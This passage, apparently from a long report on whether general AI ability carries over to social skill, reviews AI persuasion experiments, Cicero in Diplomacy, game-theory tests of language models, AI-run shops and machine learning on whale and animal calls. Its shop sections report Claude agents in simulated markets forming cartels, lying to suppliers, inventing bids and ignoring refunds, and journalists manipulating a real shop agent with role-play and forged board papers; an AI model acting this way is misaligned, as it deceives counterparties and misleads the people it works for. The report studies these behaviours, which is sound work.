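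The AI could write much faster than the human debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call the rate at which a persuader produces written content its throughput, and they tested what would happen if the AI lost this advantage.

The researchers made a second version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of about 51 words on average. The models didn't keep to a word limit reliably, so each day the researchers changed the length they asked for. They asked for (E − pM) / (1 − p) words, where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations complete. For example, if a model was halfway through its conversations and had averaged 61 words instead of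 51, they would ask for (51 − 30.5) / 0.5 = 41 words from then on.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. So the AI's entire lead over the best human group depended on its speed and message length. The researchers changed both together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

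The researchers think throughput matters because it lets the AI use more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, and about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood. The average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across the human groups and AI models, although this compares only a small number of averages. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

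### Throughput or social skill?

The tie may mean that the AI had won by saying more, not by understanding people better. If it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead when its messages were short, because it would have known which single argument would move a worried parent and which would move a taxpayer. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that a big advantage in intelligence may bring only a small one in persuasion, at least when both sides can say the same amount.

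The debaters may even have been better than the AI at some part of persuasion. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but only tied with them. If the AI gained 4.2 points by tripling its claims from 12 to 37, the same relationship would predict a lead of three or four points for the restricted AI over the debaters. The debaters seem to have made up that difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better points or listening more closely. This is a rough calculation from averages, so it is only weak evidence.

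On the other reading, a tie with elite debaters is already impressive. The models had no training for this task beyond what their developers had given them, while their opponents had years of competition, weeks of notice and hours of coaching. After coaching, the debaters also wrote about 61 words per message, about ten more than the restricted AI had to work with. Writing a lot of text quickly wouldn't help a system that couldn't hold a conversation. If someone opposes more immigration because she can't get a doctor's appointment, 300 words of unrelated facts wouldn't move her, so the AI has to recognize which facts bear on her worry.

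Both readings seem partly right, but they answer different questions. The unrestricted version is the better guide to how much influence an AI could have, because real systems won't be made to wait 92 seconds for the sake of fairness. The restricted version is more informative about whether general ability brings insight into people. In that version, the AI was about as good as the coached debaters, which is a high level for written argument about policy but may not be a high level of social skill in general. Debaters train to impress judges, and their lead of about one point over the tournament winners is within the margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

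Even a clear win at equal speed wouldn't have supported the sufficiency claim, because the models' training text included many human arguments about subjects such as immigration and the monarchy.

### Asking for money

People may say they support a cause and still give it nothing. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

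In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a control chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence. That version describes Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anything from zero to about 13 pence. It also reports that more people donated after talking to Claude, and that those who donated gave more.

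Throughput may explain this result less well. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on things it hadn't been told to do, such as helping them make a specific plan to give, and they found it more empathetic, though these ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the conversation overall. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down Claude on donations, and it might have kept some of its lead over the canvassers. The canvassers were also doing an unfamiliar version of their job, since participants couldn't hear or see them.

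### Do more capable models persuade more?

If general ability makes a model more persuasive, larger models should persuade people better than smaller ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured a model's scale by its compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. They also varied the models' instructions and their post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a huge amount of text. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the shift in people's attitudes.

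| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times more compute | 1.6 |
| 100 times more compute | 3.2 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same scale, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply from several (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply from several (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

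Scale does help. Among models that had all received the same post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.8 points. This supports a version of the correlation claim for AI, since larger models are usually better at most things. But the effect is small next to the effect of throughput. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, a developer would need more than 400 times the compute to gain the 4.2 points that the AI in the 2026 study got from unrestricted speed and length. (The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough comparison.)

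Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The GPT-4o of March 2025 shifted attitudes by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. According to Clark, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the most persuasive models in the 2026 study, ahead of those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, did better than the newer GPT-5.4. A developer's choices in post-training can apparently matter more than a model's size or release date.

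The instructions also give some idea of how the models persuade. Telling them to rely on facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that require more attention to the listener, moral reframing (defending a policy in terms of the other person's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Extra information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, never added more than one point.

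This could mean that models are bad at using information about a person, or that such information helps little in a short argument about policy. The second explanation is plausible, because the person's objections already appear in the chat. The results fit less well with the idea that AI wins by detecting each person's hidden weaknesses.

When models made more factual claims, they also tended to make more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that makes many claims may run out of good ones. The false claims themselves don't seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

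### Learning to persuade without practice

Before these results, some people expected AI persuasion to lag far behind AI mathematics. They reasoned that a program can check millions of proofs or pieces of code at little cost, whereas a persuader needs feedback from real people, which is slow and expensive to collect. Practice on other AIs might teach the wrong lessons. They therefore expected even very advanced systems to have poor social skills.

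The conclusion was wrong for text conversations about policy, where ordinary commercial models beat every group of humans. The premises were less wrong. The models did lack practice, but they seem to have made up for it with knowledge they already had. They also benefited indirectly from feedback, because the instruction to use facts came from the 2025 study, in which researchers had tried eight strategies on tens of thousands of people.

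In that study, the researchers also tried training models on feedback directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. This method gained little for commercial models (third row from the bottom of the scale table), but it raised a small downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

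The feedback is also cheaper than the argument assumes. The 2026 study paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, excluding fees and time spent on questionnaires. A large AI company could easily afford many times that. It also has its users' conversations, in which people sometimes say they have changed their minds. Hackenburg's team keep most of their transcripts private, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

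Feedback on lasting influence would take longer to collect. A rating straight after a chat takes seconds, but a company has to wait a year to learn whether someone is still convinced by then.

### Is there a low ceiling on persuasion?

Another argument for scepticism is that persuasion leaves little room for extraordinary skill. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a genius can't do any better, while in chess a few players can beat everyone else. On this view, persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe, because people are unpredictable and resist manipulation, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers, and famous politicians owe a lot to the circumstances of their time.

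There may well be a limit to how persuasive anyone can be with 50 or 60 words at a time, and some of the 2026 results fit this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within the same group typically differed in true ability by only about 0.7 points, which is very small for people with such different personalities. Coaching hardly helped, and the restricted AI did almost exactly as well as the best humans.

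But the unrestricted AI was well above that limit, moving people nearly three times as far as ordinary persuaders did and about four points further than the best human group. So if persuasion has a ceiling, it is higher than the best human performance suggested, at least for a persuader who can type very fast. We don't know how much higher. The 2025 study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, but untried combinations could do better.

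The ceiling argument is also flawed because noisy outcomes don't imply a limit on skill. A casino can't predict the next spin of the roulette wheel, but it still profits from a small advantage on each bet. Likewise, four extra points would be hard to notice in a single conversation, where mood and chance matter more, but over a million conversations they could decide a close referendum if the effect lasted until the vote.

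### Attention, trust and time

The experiments gave persuaders several things they would normally have to get for themselves. To stop the surgeon, the nurse in the earlier example needed a way to reach him and enough of his trust that he would listen. Here the researchers paid people to talk to a stranger, and a typical conversation about policy lasted about 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would close the chat window. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so an AI that can't hold people's attention loses much of its effect.

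The conversations also took place entirely in text, which suits a language model. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Outside the study, campaigners can paste in prepared answers, so the human disadvantage in throughput may be smaller. In person, a human could use tone of voice, reputation and visible sincerity, but the evidence that these help much is mixed. Earlier studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

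The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The AI may not outperform a doctor or an old friend, who may need far fewer than 37 facts because the listener already trusts them. People might also dismiss arguments they know an AI wrote, although labeling arguments as AI-written hasn't reduced persuasion in the research so far.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the others. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for AI and human persuaders alike. The researchers gave participants from the donation experiment another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated. The effect of a single conversation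 seems to fade, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its case, and these experiments didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last.

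## AI in the game Diplomacy and in charge of a shop

Players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate with the same people for hours, and a shopkeeper may serve the same customers for months. Unlike a persuader in a single conversation about policy, they may have to keep promises, and the people they deal with can remember what they said, push back and try tricks of their own. AI systems have played Diplomacy and run shops, with uneven results.

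### Why talk matters in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players first talk to one another in private and can say anything they like. Then they all submit written orders, which take effect at the same moment. There are no dice, and every army or fleet is equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory fails unless a second unit, which can belong to another player, supports it.

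Suppose England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea next to Sweden. England offers to support a German move into Sweden, from which Germany could attack Russia the following turn, and Germany accepts. Germany may then order an attack on Norway instead, and the rules don't penalize lying. The players start out roughly equal, so each needs allies to get ahead. But each wants to win alone, so every ally eventually has a reason to betray the others.

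Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, combined a planning component with a language model. The planner chose a set of moves, such as sending a French fleet to Portugal and a French army to Piedmont, and the language model then wrote messages to the other players to fit those moves. Cicero negotiated in ordinary English, whereas several earlier programs had used a stripped-down code.

In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played several games. Newspapers credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery. But a player can also win with excellent moves and mediocre talk, so the league results couldn't show whether Cicero had relied on its moves or its talk.

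### Where Cicero's wins came from

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of strategy and communication in two experiments. In the first, copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote as they normally would. In another third, only their messages about moves got through. In the rest, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

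Sending meaningful messages made hardly any difference to how well Cicero did. It gained 0.2 more supply centres with the better of the two kinds of real message than with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). The country it drew mattered far more, as it gained 2.8 more centres playing France than playing Russia.

Talk might matter more against people, so the second experiment had 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Before each round of talks, the people entered their planned moves, and the software recorded Cicero's. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player's final orders included the suggested move and their original plan didn't. For example, England persuades Germany if Germany planned to sail to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it.

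| | Cicero to a person | Person to a person | Person to Cicero | Cicero to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that changed the other player's orders | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.57% |
| Messages the receiver marked as a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | – | – |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the people. At that level, they would have had only about a one in a hundred chance of winning 20 or more, so Cicero was probably the better player. Its lead varied a lot by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people, but as Italy it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9.

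Yet Cicero's suggestions changed people's orders only about half as often as other people's suggestions did. Each copy partly made up for this by sending nearly twice as many messages as each person. The AI's advantage in the experiments with debaters also depended on how much it could write.

The low success rate may reflect players' distrust of Cicero rather than a failure to understand people. The players knew from the start that they were facing an AI, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents it controlled. They suspected its messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected one another's, although it seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. That last comparison is weak, because the software that detected broken promises was right only about half the time. Players also lied to Cicero more, in roughly 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages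 to one another.

Distrust is probably only part of the explanation. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as transactional. Cicero proposed good moves but didn't build alliances the way top human players do. The turns lasted only ten minutes. The software could also detect persuasion only from one message to the next, so it missed alliances that players built over a long conversation.

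Cicero combines great strategic skill with weak persuasion, but it is a poor test of whether strategic skill improves persuasion, because its designers put planning and language in separate components. A better planner could give the language model better moves to propose, but couldn't make it write more convincingly. A general-purpose language model uses the same network to plan and to talk, so gains in one are more likely to help the other.

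### Games between language models

Researchers have also given general language models much simpler games, for which good play can be calculated exactly. In *Bach or Stravinsky*, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose going together is worth 2 points to the person who gets their favourite and 1 point to the other, and going alone is worth nothing. If they alternate between the composers for ten rounds, each gets 15 points. If one always insists on Bach, the other can give in every time and get 10 points to the first player's 20, or hold out and leave both with nothing.

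People usually settle into taking turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 instead chose its own favourite in every round. When the researchers asked, it could predict that the other player would alternate, but it didn't act on the prediction. It coordinated significantly better when told to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. So GPT-4 had some of the understanding it needed but failed to use it, much as models on SimpleToM failed to use information about what a character knew.

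In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Over repeated rounds, GPT-4 never cooperated again once the other player had defected, even if that player went back to cooperating. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more forgiving than people tend to be. These look like differences in disposition more than in ability, since a model can work out the best reply and still be too inclined to cooperate or retaliate to play it.

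Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor standard ways of adding reasoning "reliably improve social strategic behavior". That would be important evidence against general intelligence carrying over to social tasks, but the conclusion rests mainly on two sets of tests from 2024.

GTBench is a set of ten games that includes tic-tac-toe, Nim, a simple form of poker and a negotiation. Asking models to reason step by step didn't always help. Training on code helped a great deal, which is evidence that a technical skill can carry over to strategy. But tic-tac-toe and Nim need calculation and hardly any insight into the opponent, so the benefit may not extend to social strategy.

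On EgoSocialArena, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did about as well on social measures as one with 8 billion. This is the main evidence that size doesn't help, and it comes from one pair of models. On GTBench, by contrast, other freely downloadable models trailed GPT-4 in complex games, but the 70-billion version did not. Reasoning also seemed to help on EgoSocialArena. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, did better than the other models, which the review attributes mainly to its logical and mathematical reasoning. Even so, every model scored at least 11% below people.

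A 2025 word-guessing game called Decrypto is better evidence for the review's conclusion. Models have to send hints that a partner will understand. Reasoning models did worse at this than older models without long reasoning, and all of them did worse than people. Together, the results justify the answer "not reliably", but they don't show that more capable models gain nothing. Most of the models are also now two or three years old.

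### Stronger and weaker models in a market

A newer experiment found a clear advantage for the stronger model. *Project Deal* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then got $100 to spend, and it advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking with that person.

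The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, with people handing over the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. In the real run, people bought an average of 2.7 items and sold the same number, so at that rate the price differences would have cost someone represented by Haiku about $14.

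Bargaining style mattered much less than the choice of model. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

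Because models were assigned to agents at random within the mixed runs, this is good evidence for the correlation claim among AI models, at least for these two. Every negotiation was between Claude agents, so it doesn't show that Opus is better at reading people. Some of Opus's advantage may come from knowing what things are worth. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Setting the higher opening price may take knowledge of rubies, but holding firm is closer to social skill.

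### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports what happened when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude's customers were human, and many of them tried to cheat it. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

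Staff called the shopkeeper Claudius. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email Andon Labs, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. It also refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money, and much of the loss came from concessions that customers talked it into. Customers got discount codes by asking, and others then used those codes to lower prices Claudius had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube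 as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

One customer pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind.

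### Better tools and an AI boss

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Anthropic didn't train either model for shopkeeping. It gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, a better web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

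Anthropic counts the required checks among the most useful changes. It compares them to bureaucratic procedures, which let an organization avoid repeating a mistake even if the employee on duty doesn't remember it.

Claudius also got an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

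Customers could still trick the shop. One asked about a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that US law bans onion futures. A different customer claimed that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then mistook the vote on a name for an election and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the boss.

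Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried both versions in their newsroom. About 70 journalists could talk to the first version, which used Sonnet 3.7. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which the journalist had made up, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

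The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, resisted for a while. Then a reporter showed it a forged company document and minutes of an invented board meeting as evidence that the board had suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted it, and the shop made everything free again.

### What caused the failures

Poor understanding of people is only one of several possible causes of these failures, but it is the one most relevant to whether general ability carries over to social tasks. If an AI shopkeeper loses money because it can't see what it paid for the stock, the loss isn't evidence of poor social skill. The table lists the most likely causes of some of the failures.

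| Failure | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Missing tools | Losses became rare after it could see costs and had to check prices |
| Bringing back discounts it had abolished | Missing memory, agreeableness | It had accepted the case against them days earlier |
| Giving goods away | Agreeableness | Customers often had only to ask |
| Letting a $100 offer for a $15 drink pass | Poor business judgement | An agreeable shopkeeper would have said yes |
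| Charging $3 for a drink that was free in the next fridge | Possibly poor understanding of people | A customer had told it, and it still didn't change course |
| Believing forged papers and invented votes | Poor understanding of people, agreeableness, or no way to check | A person might have suspected a trick or telephoned someone |

Anthropic's main explanation is agreeableness. Developers train models like Claude to help whoever is talking to them. In most jobs this is what the user wants, but a shop's customers want low prices and its owner wants profit. Anthropic says the models made decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. If this is right, Claudius may have known that a customer was taking advantage of it and given the discount anyway.

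The forged board papers are harder to classify. Theory of mind ordinarily includes recognizing that someone might benefit from a lie and so doubting what they say, and both agents failed at this. But they also had no easy way to check, whereas a human shop assistant could walk over to a supposed board member's desk. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested to the newspaper that the model may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window filled as the conversations piled up. The version in the newsroom also had fewer safeguards than the Claude that ordinary customers use.

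A simple experiment could help separate these causes. Researchers could show the same model a record of the conversation, say it happened at another shop, and ask whether the customer was lying. If the model now spotted the lie it had believed as the shopkeeper, its main problem would be acting on what it understood. If it missed the lie again, the problem would be understanding. Researchers could also give the memory and checking tools to only some copies of the model. Project Vend changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

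The shop test also had no human comparison. Few new shop assistants face dozens of investigative journalists who treat robbing the shop as a game. A person would probably not have believed they were a Soviet vending machine, but we don't know how many people would have been fooled by official-looking minutes.

### When the shopkeeper does the cheating

Claude models have behaved very differently in simulated shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that Andon Labs designed, in which an AI runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The AI has to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and its score is the average over five runs. In a related version, several AI shopkeepers compete.

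Futurism reports that in the competitive version, Claude formed a cartel to raise prices, and bottled water went up to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, lied to a supplier about having a lower offer from someone else, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices.

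Training a model to be helpful doesn't seem to make giveaways like those in the office unavoidable. It seems that newer training, or a clear instruction to make as much money as possible, can instead lead a model to lie to get a better deal. But the shop involved different models in a different setting, and lying to a simulated supplier may be easier than lying to a colleague who can ask to see the other offer.

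The scores in these tests reflect willingness to cheat as well as social skill, so a dishonest model can earn more than an equally skilled honest one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived others less than earlier models and made less money. Its honesty may have reduced its profit. It may also have been easier to fool, since Anthropic found it somewhat more vulnerable than its predecessor to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads.

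Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says the model invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a contest with Opus 5 and another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also broke its word, proposing a minimum price and soon undercutting it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

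Ignoring refunds can be profitable in a simulation that ends after a year, but a real shop depends on customers coming back and on staff who are willing to stay. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop that Andon Labs opened in 2026, where an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human employees serve customers and fill the shelves. One of Luna's early mistakes was ordering too many candles, which had nothing to do with understanding people (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

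## Machine learning on the communication of whales, dolphins and other animals

The AI systems that haggle and run shops learned from an enormous written record of people dealing with one another. Whales and dolphins have left no such record, so a machine has to start from their sounds and behaviour. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, writes that we are "on the verge of decoding animal communication". Reports like this tend to treat four separate tasks as the same, and success at one may be only weak evidence of success at the others.

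| Task | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying calls | Which species is this? | Recordings that experts have labelled, and others kept back for testing |
| Finding structure | Do whales combine their clicks in regular ways? | Many recordings that show who called and when |
| Establishing meaning | Does this call warn others about a hawk? | Observations of what callers and listeners do, then experiments on listeners |
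| Communicating back | Can a machine give the warning? | Animals that respond to the machine as they do to their own kind |

### Recognizing who is calling

The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit, built a model that takes a recording and a written question and answers in words. In *NatureLM-audio*, Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) describe connecting a program that processes sound to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They trained the combined model on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from Xeno-canto, an online collection of mostly bird sounds, and on smaller collections of other animals' sounds. They also included about 690 hours of human speech and 440 hours of musical notes. Some of the speech and music exercises, such as estimating a note's pitch or counting the people talking at once, resembled a biologist's work.

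The researchers left 200 species out of the model's training data. The model identified the right one of these species 34.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and 1.4% for a general audio model. An earlier animal-sound model that had trained on them was right 68.7% of the time.

A model can name a species missing from its training data if it was trained on recordings of related species. The researchers chose the test species from genera with at least 150 training examples, and the model did best when it gave the animal's full classification, from phylum down to species. The scoring software matched each answer to the most similarly spelled name on a list. The list seems to include only one lapwing of the genus *Vanellus*, so a model that named a different *Vanellus* lapwing would probably have got credit. Recognizing a call as a lapwing's is useful, but it is easier than naming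 the exact species, so the result makes the task sound harder than it was. When the researchers excluded whole genera from training, accuracy fell to 14.8%, compared with 1% for guessing.

Aza Raskin, the organization's president, says that "teaching the model human language and music first" helps it understand animals, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Use AI To Decode Animal Communication*. This would be a literal case of transfer. Robinson and colleagues tested this claim by training two versions of the model, one without the speech and music. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

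| | With speech and music | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One zebra finch or several? | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| Species not in training | 32.2 | 35.4 |
| Genera not in training | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Families not in training | 23.9 | 33.0 |
| Song or call? | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Life stage | 70.2 | 69.0 |

Speech and music clearly helped only with counting finches, where the version without them answered "more than one" every time. The model had practised counting human speakers, which is nearly the same task. On unfamiliar species, which Raskin gives as an example of the model's success, the version without speech and music did slightly better, and on unfamiliar families it was about nine points ahead. He is also wrong about the order, at least for this model, which learned to name species before it got any speech or music. (Llama had already learned from human writing.)

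Even the gain in counting may be fragile. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report that a newer version of the model scored 50.1% on the finches, no better than guessing.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose audio models, Audio Flamingo Next and Qwen3-Omni. On seven collections of bird recordings, the two models named the right species 0.1% and 1.2% of the time, while the original NatureLM-audio averaged 53.6%. The general-purpose models mostly answered "Bird" or "None". The researchers left out proprietary models because they were expensive and often failed to answer, so the strongest general models might do better.

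General ability helped much more when the models didn't need to know any names. In one task, a model heard examples of different crow calls and had to match a new call to one of them. Qwen3-Omni got 62% right, while the newer NatureLM-audio got 24%, close to chance. On a similar task with unfamiliar species, they scored 48% and 27%. This supports the learning claim, since a model with little knowledge of animals could use examples it had just heard. Practice still mattered, as NatureLM-audio's scores rose to 71.5% and 65% after training on artificial exercises of the same kind.

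### Structure in sperm whale clicks

Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks, called codas, when they socialize and between deep dives for food. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, found that four features account for much of the variation:

- Rhythm is the relative spacing of the clicks. There are 18 rhythms.
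- Tempo is how long the whole coda lasts. Durations cluster around five values.
- Rubato is a gradual change in duration from one coda to the next.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end, which appears in about 4% of codas.

The whales seem to notice these features. When two whales' codas overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with the 0.129 seconds we would expect if the whales had matched only coda type. After an ornamented coda, the other whale was more likely to join in, pause or stop.

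Whales commonly use at least 143 combinations of the features. If they could combine all 18 rhythms and five tempos, with or without an ornament and with rising, falling or steady duration, they would have 540 codas. Choosing among 540 equally likely signals conveys log₂ 540, or about 9 bits, compared with 4.4 bits for 21 signals. This calculation gives an upper limit on the information a coda could convey and does not measure how much it actually conveys.

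The data consist of 8,719 codas that researchers recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018, from at least 60 whales. Most codas last less than two seconds, so the clicking adds up to less than about five hours. If each coda were a word, the collection would be the length of a long magazine article. For the features that depend on which whale called when, the researchers had only 3,948 codas, from recorders attached to whales with suction cups.

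*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* reports that codas differ not only in timing but also in which frequencies are strongest, much as human vowels do. The paper calls two of these patterns the *a*-coda vowel and the *i*-coda vowel. Both occur with the same click patterns, so a whale can apparently vary the vowel and the click pattern fairly independently. But "vowel" is an analogy here. Changing the vowel in "bat" gives "bit", which means something else, but we can't tell from the way codas combine whether changing a coda's vowel makes any difference to another whale.

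Codas also seem to have less internal structure than human rhythms. *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication* (January 2026) searched both for repeated phrases of three or more notes. Such phrases contained 88.8% of the notes in human music and 82.1% of those in codas. But the human rhythms often reused small phrases within a measure, while the codas directly repeated only whole rhythm types.

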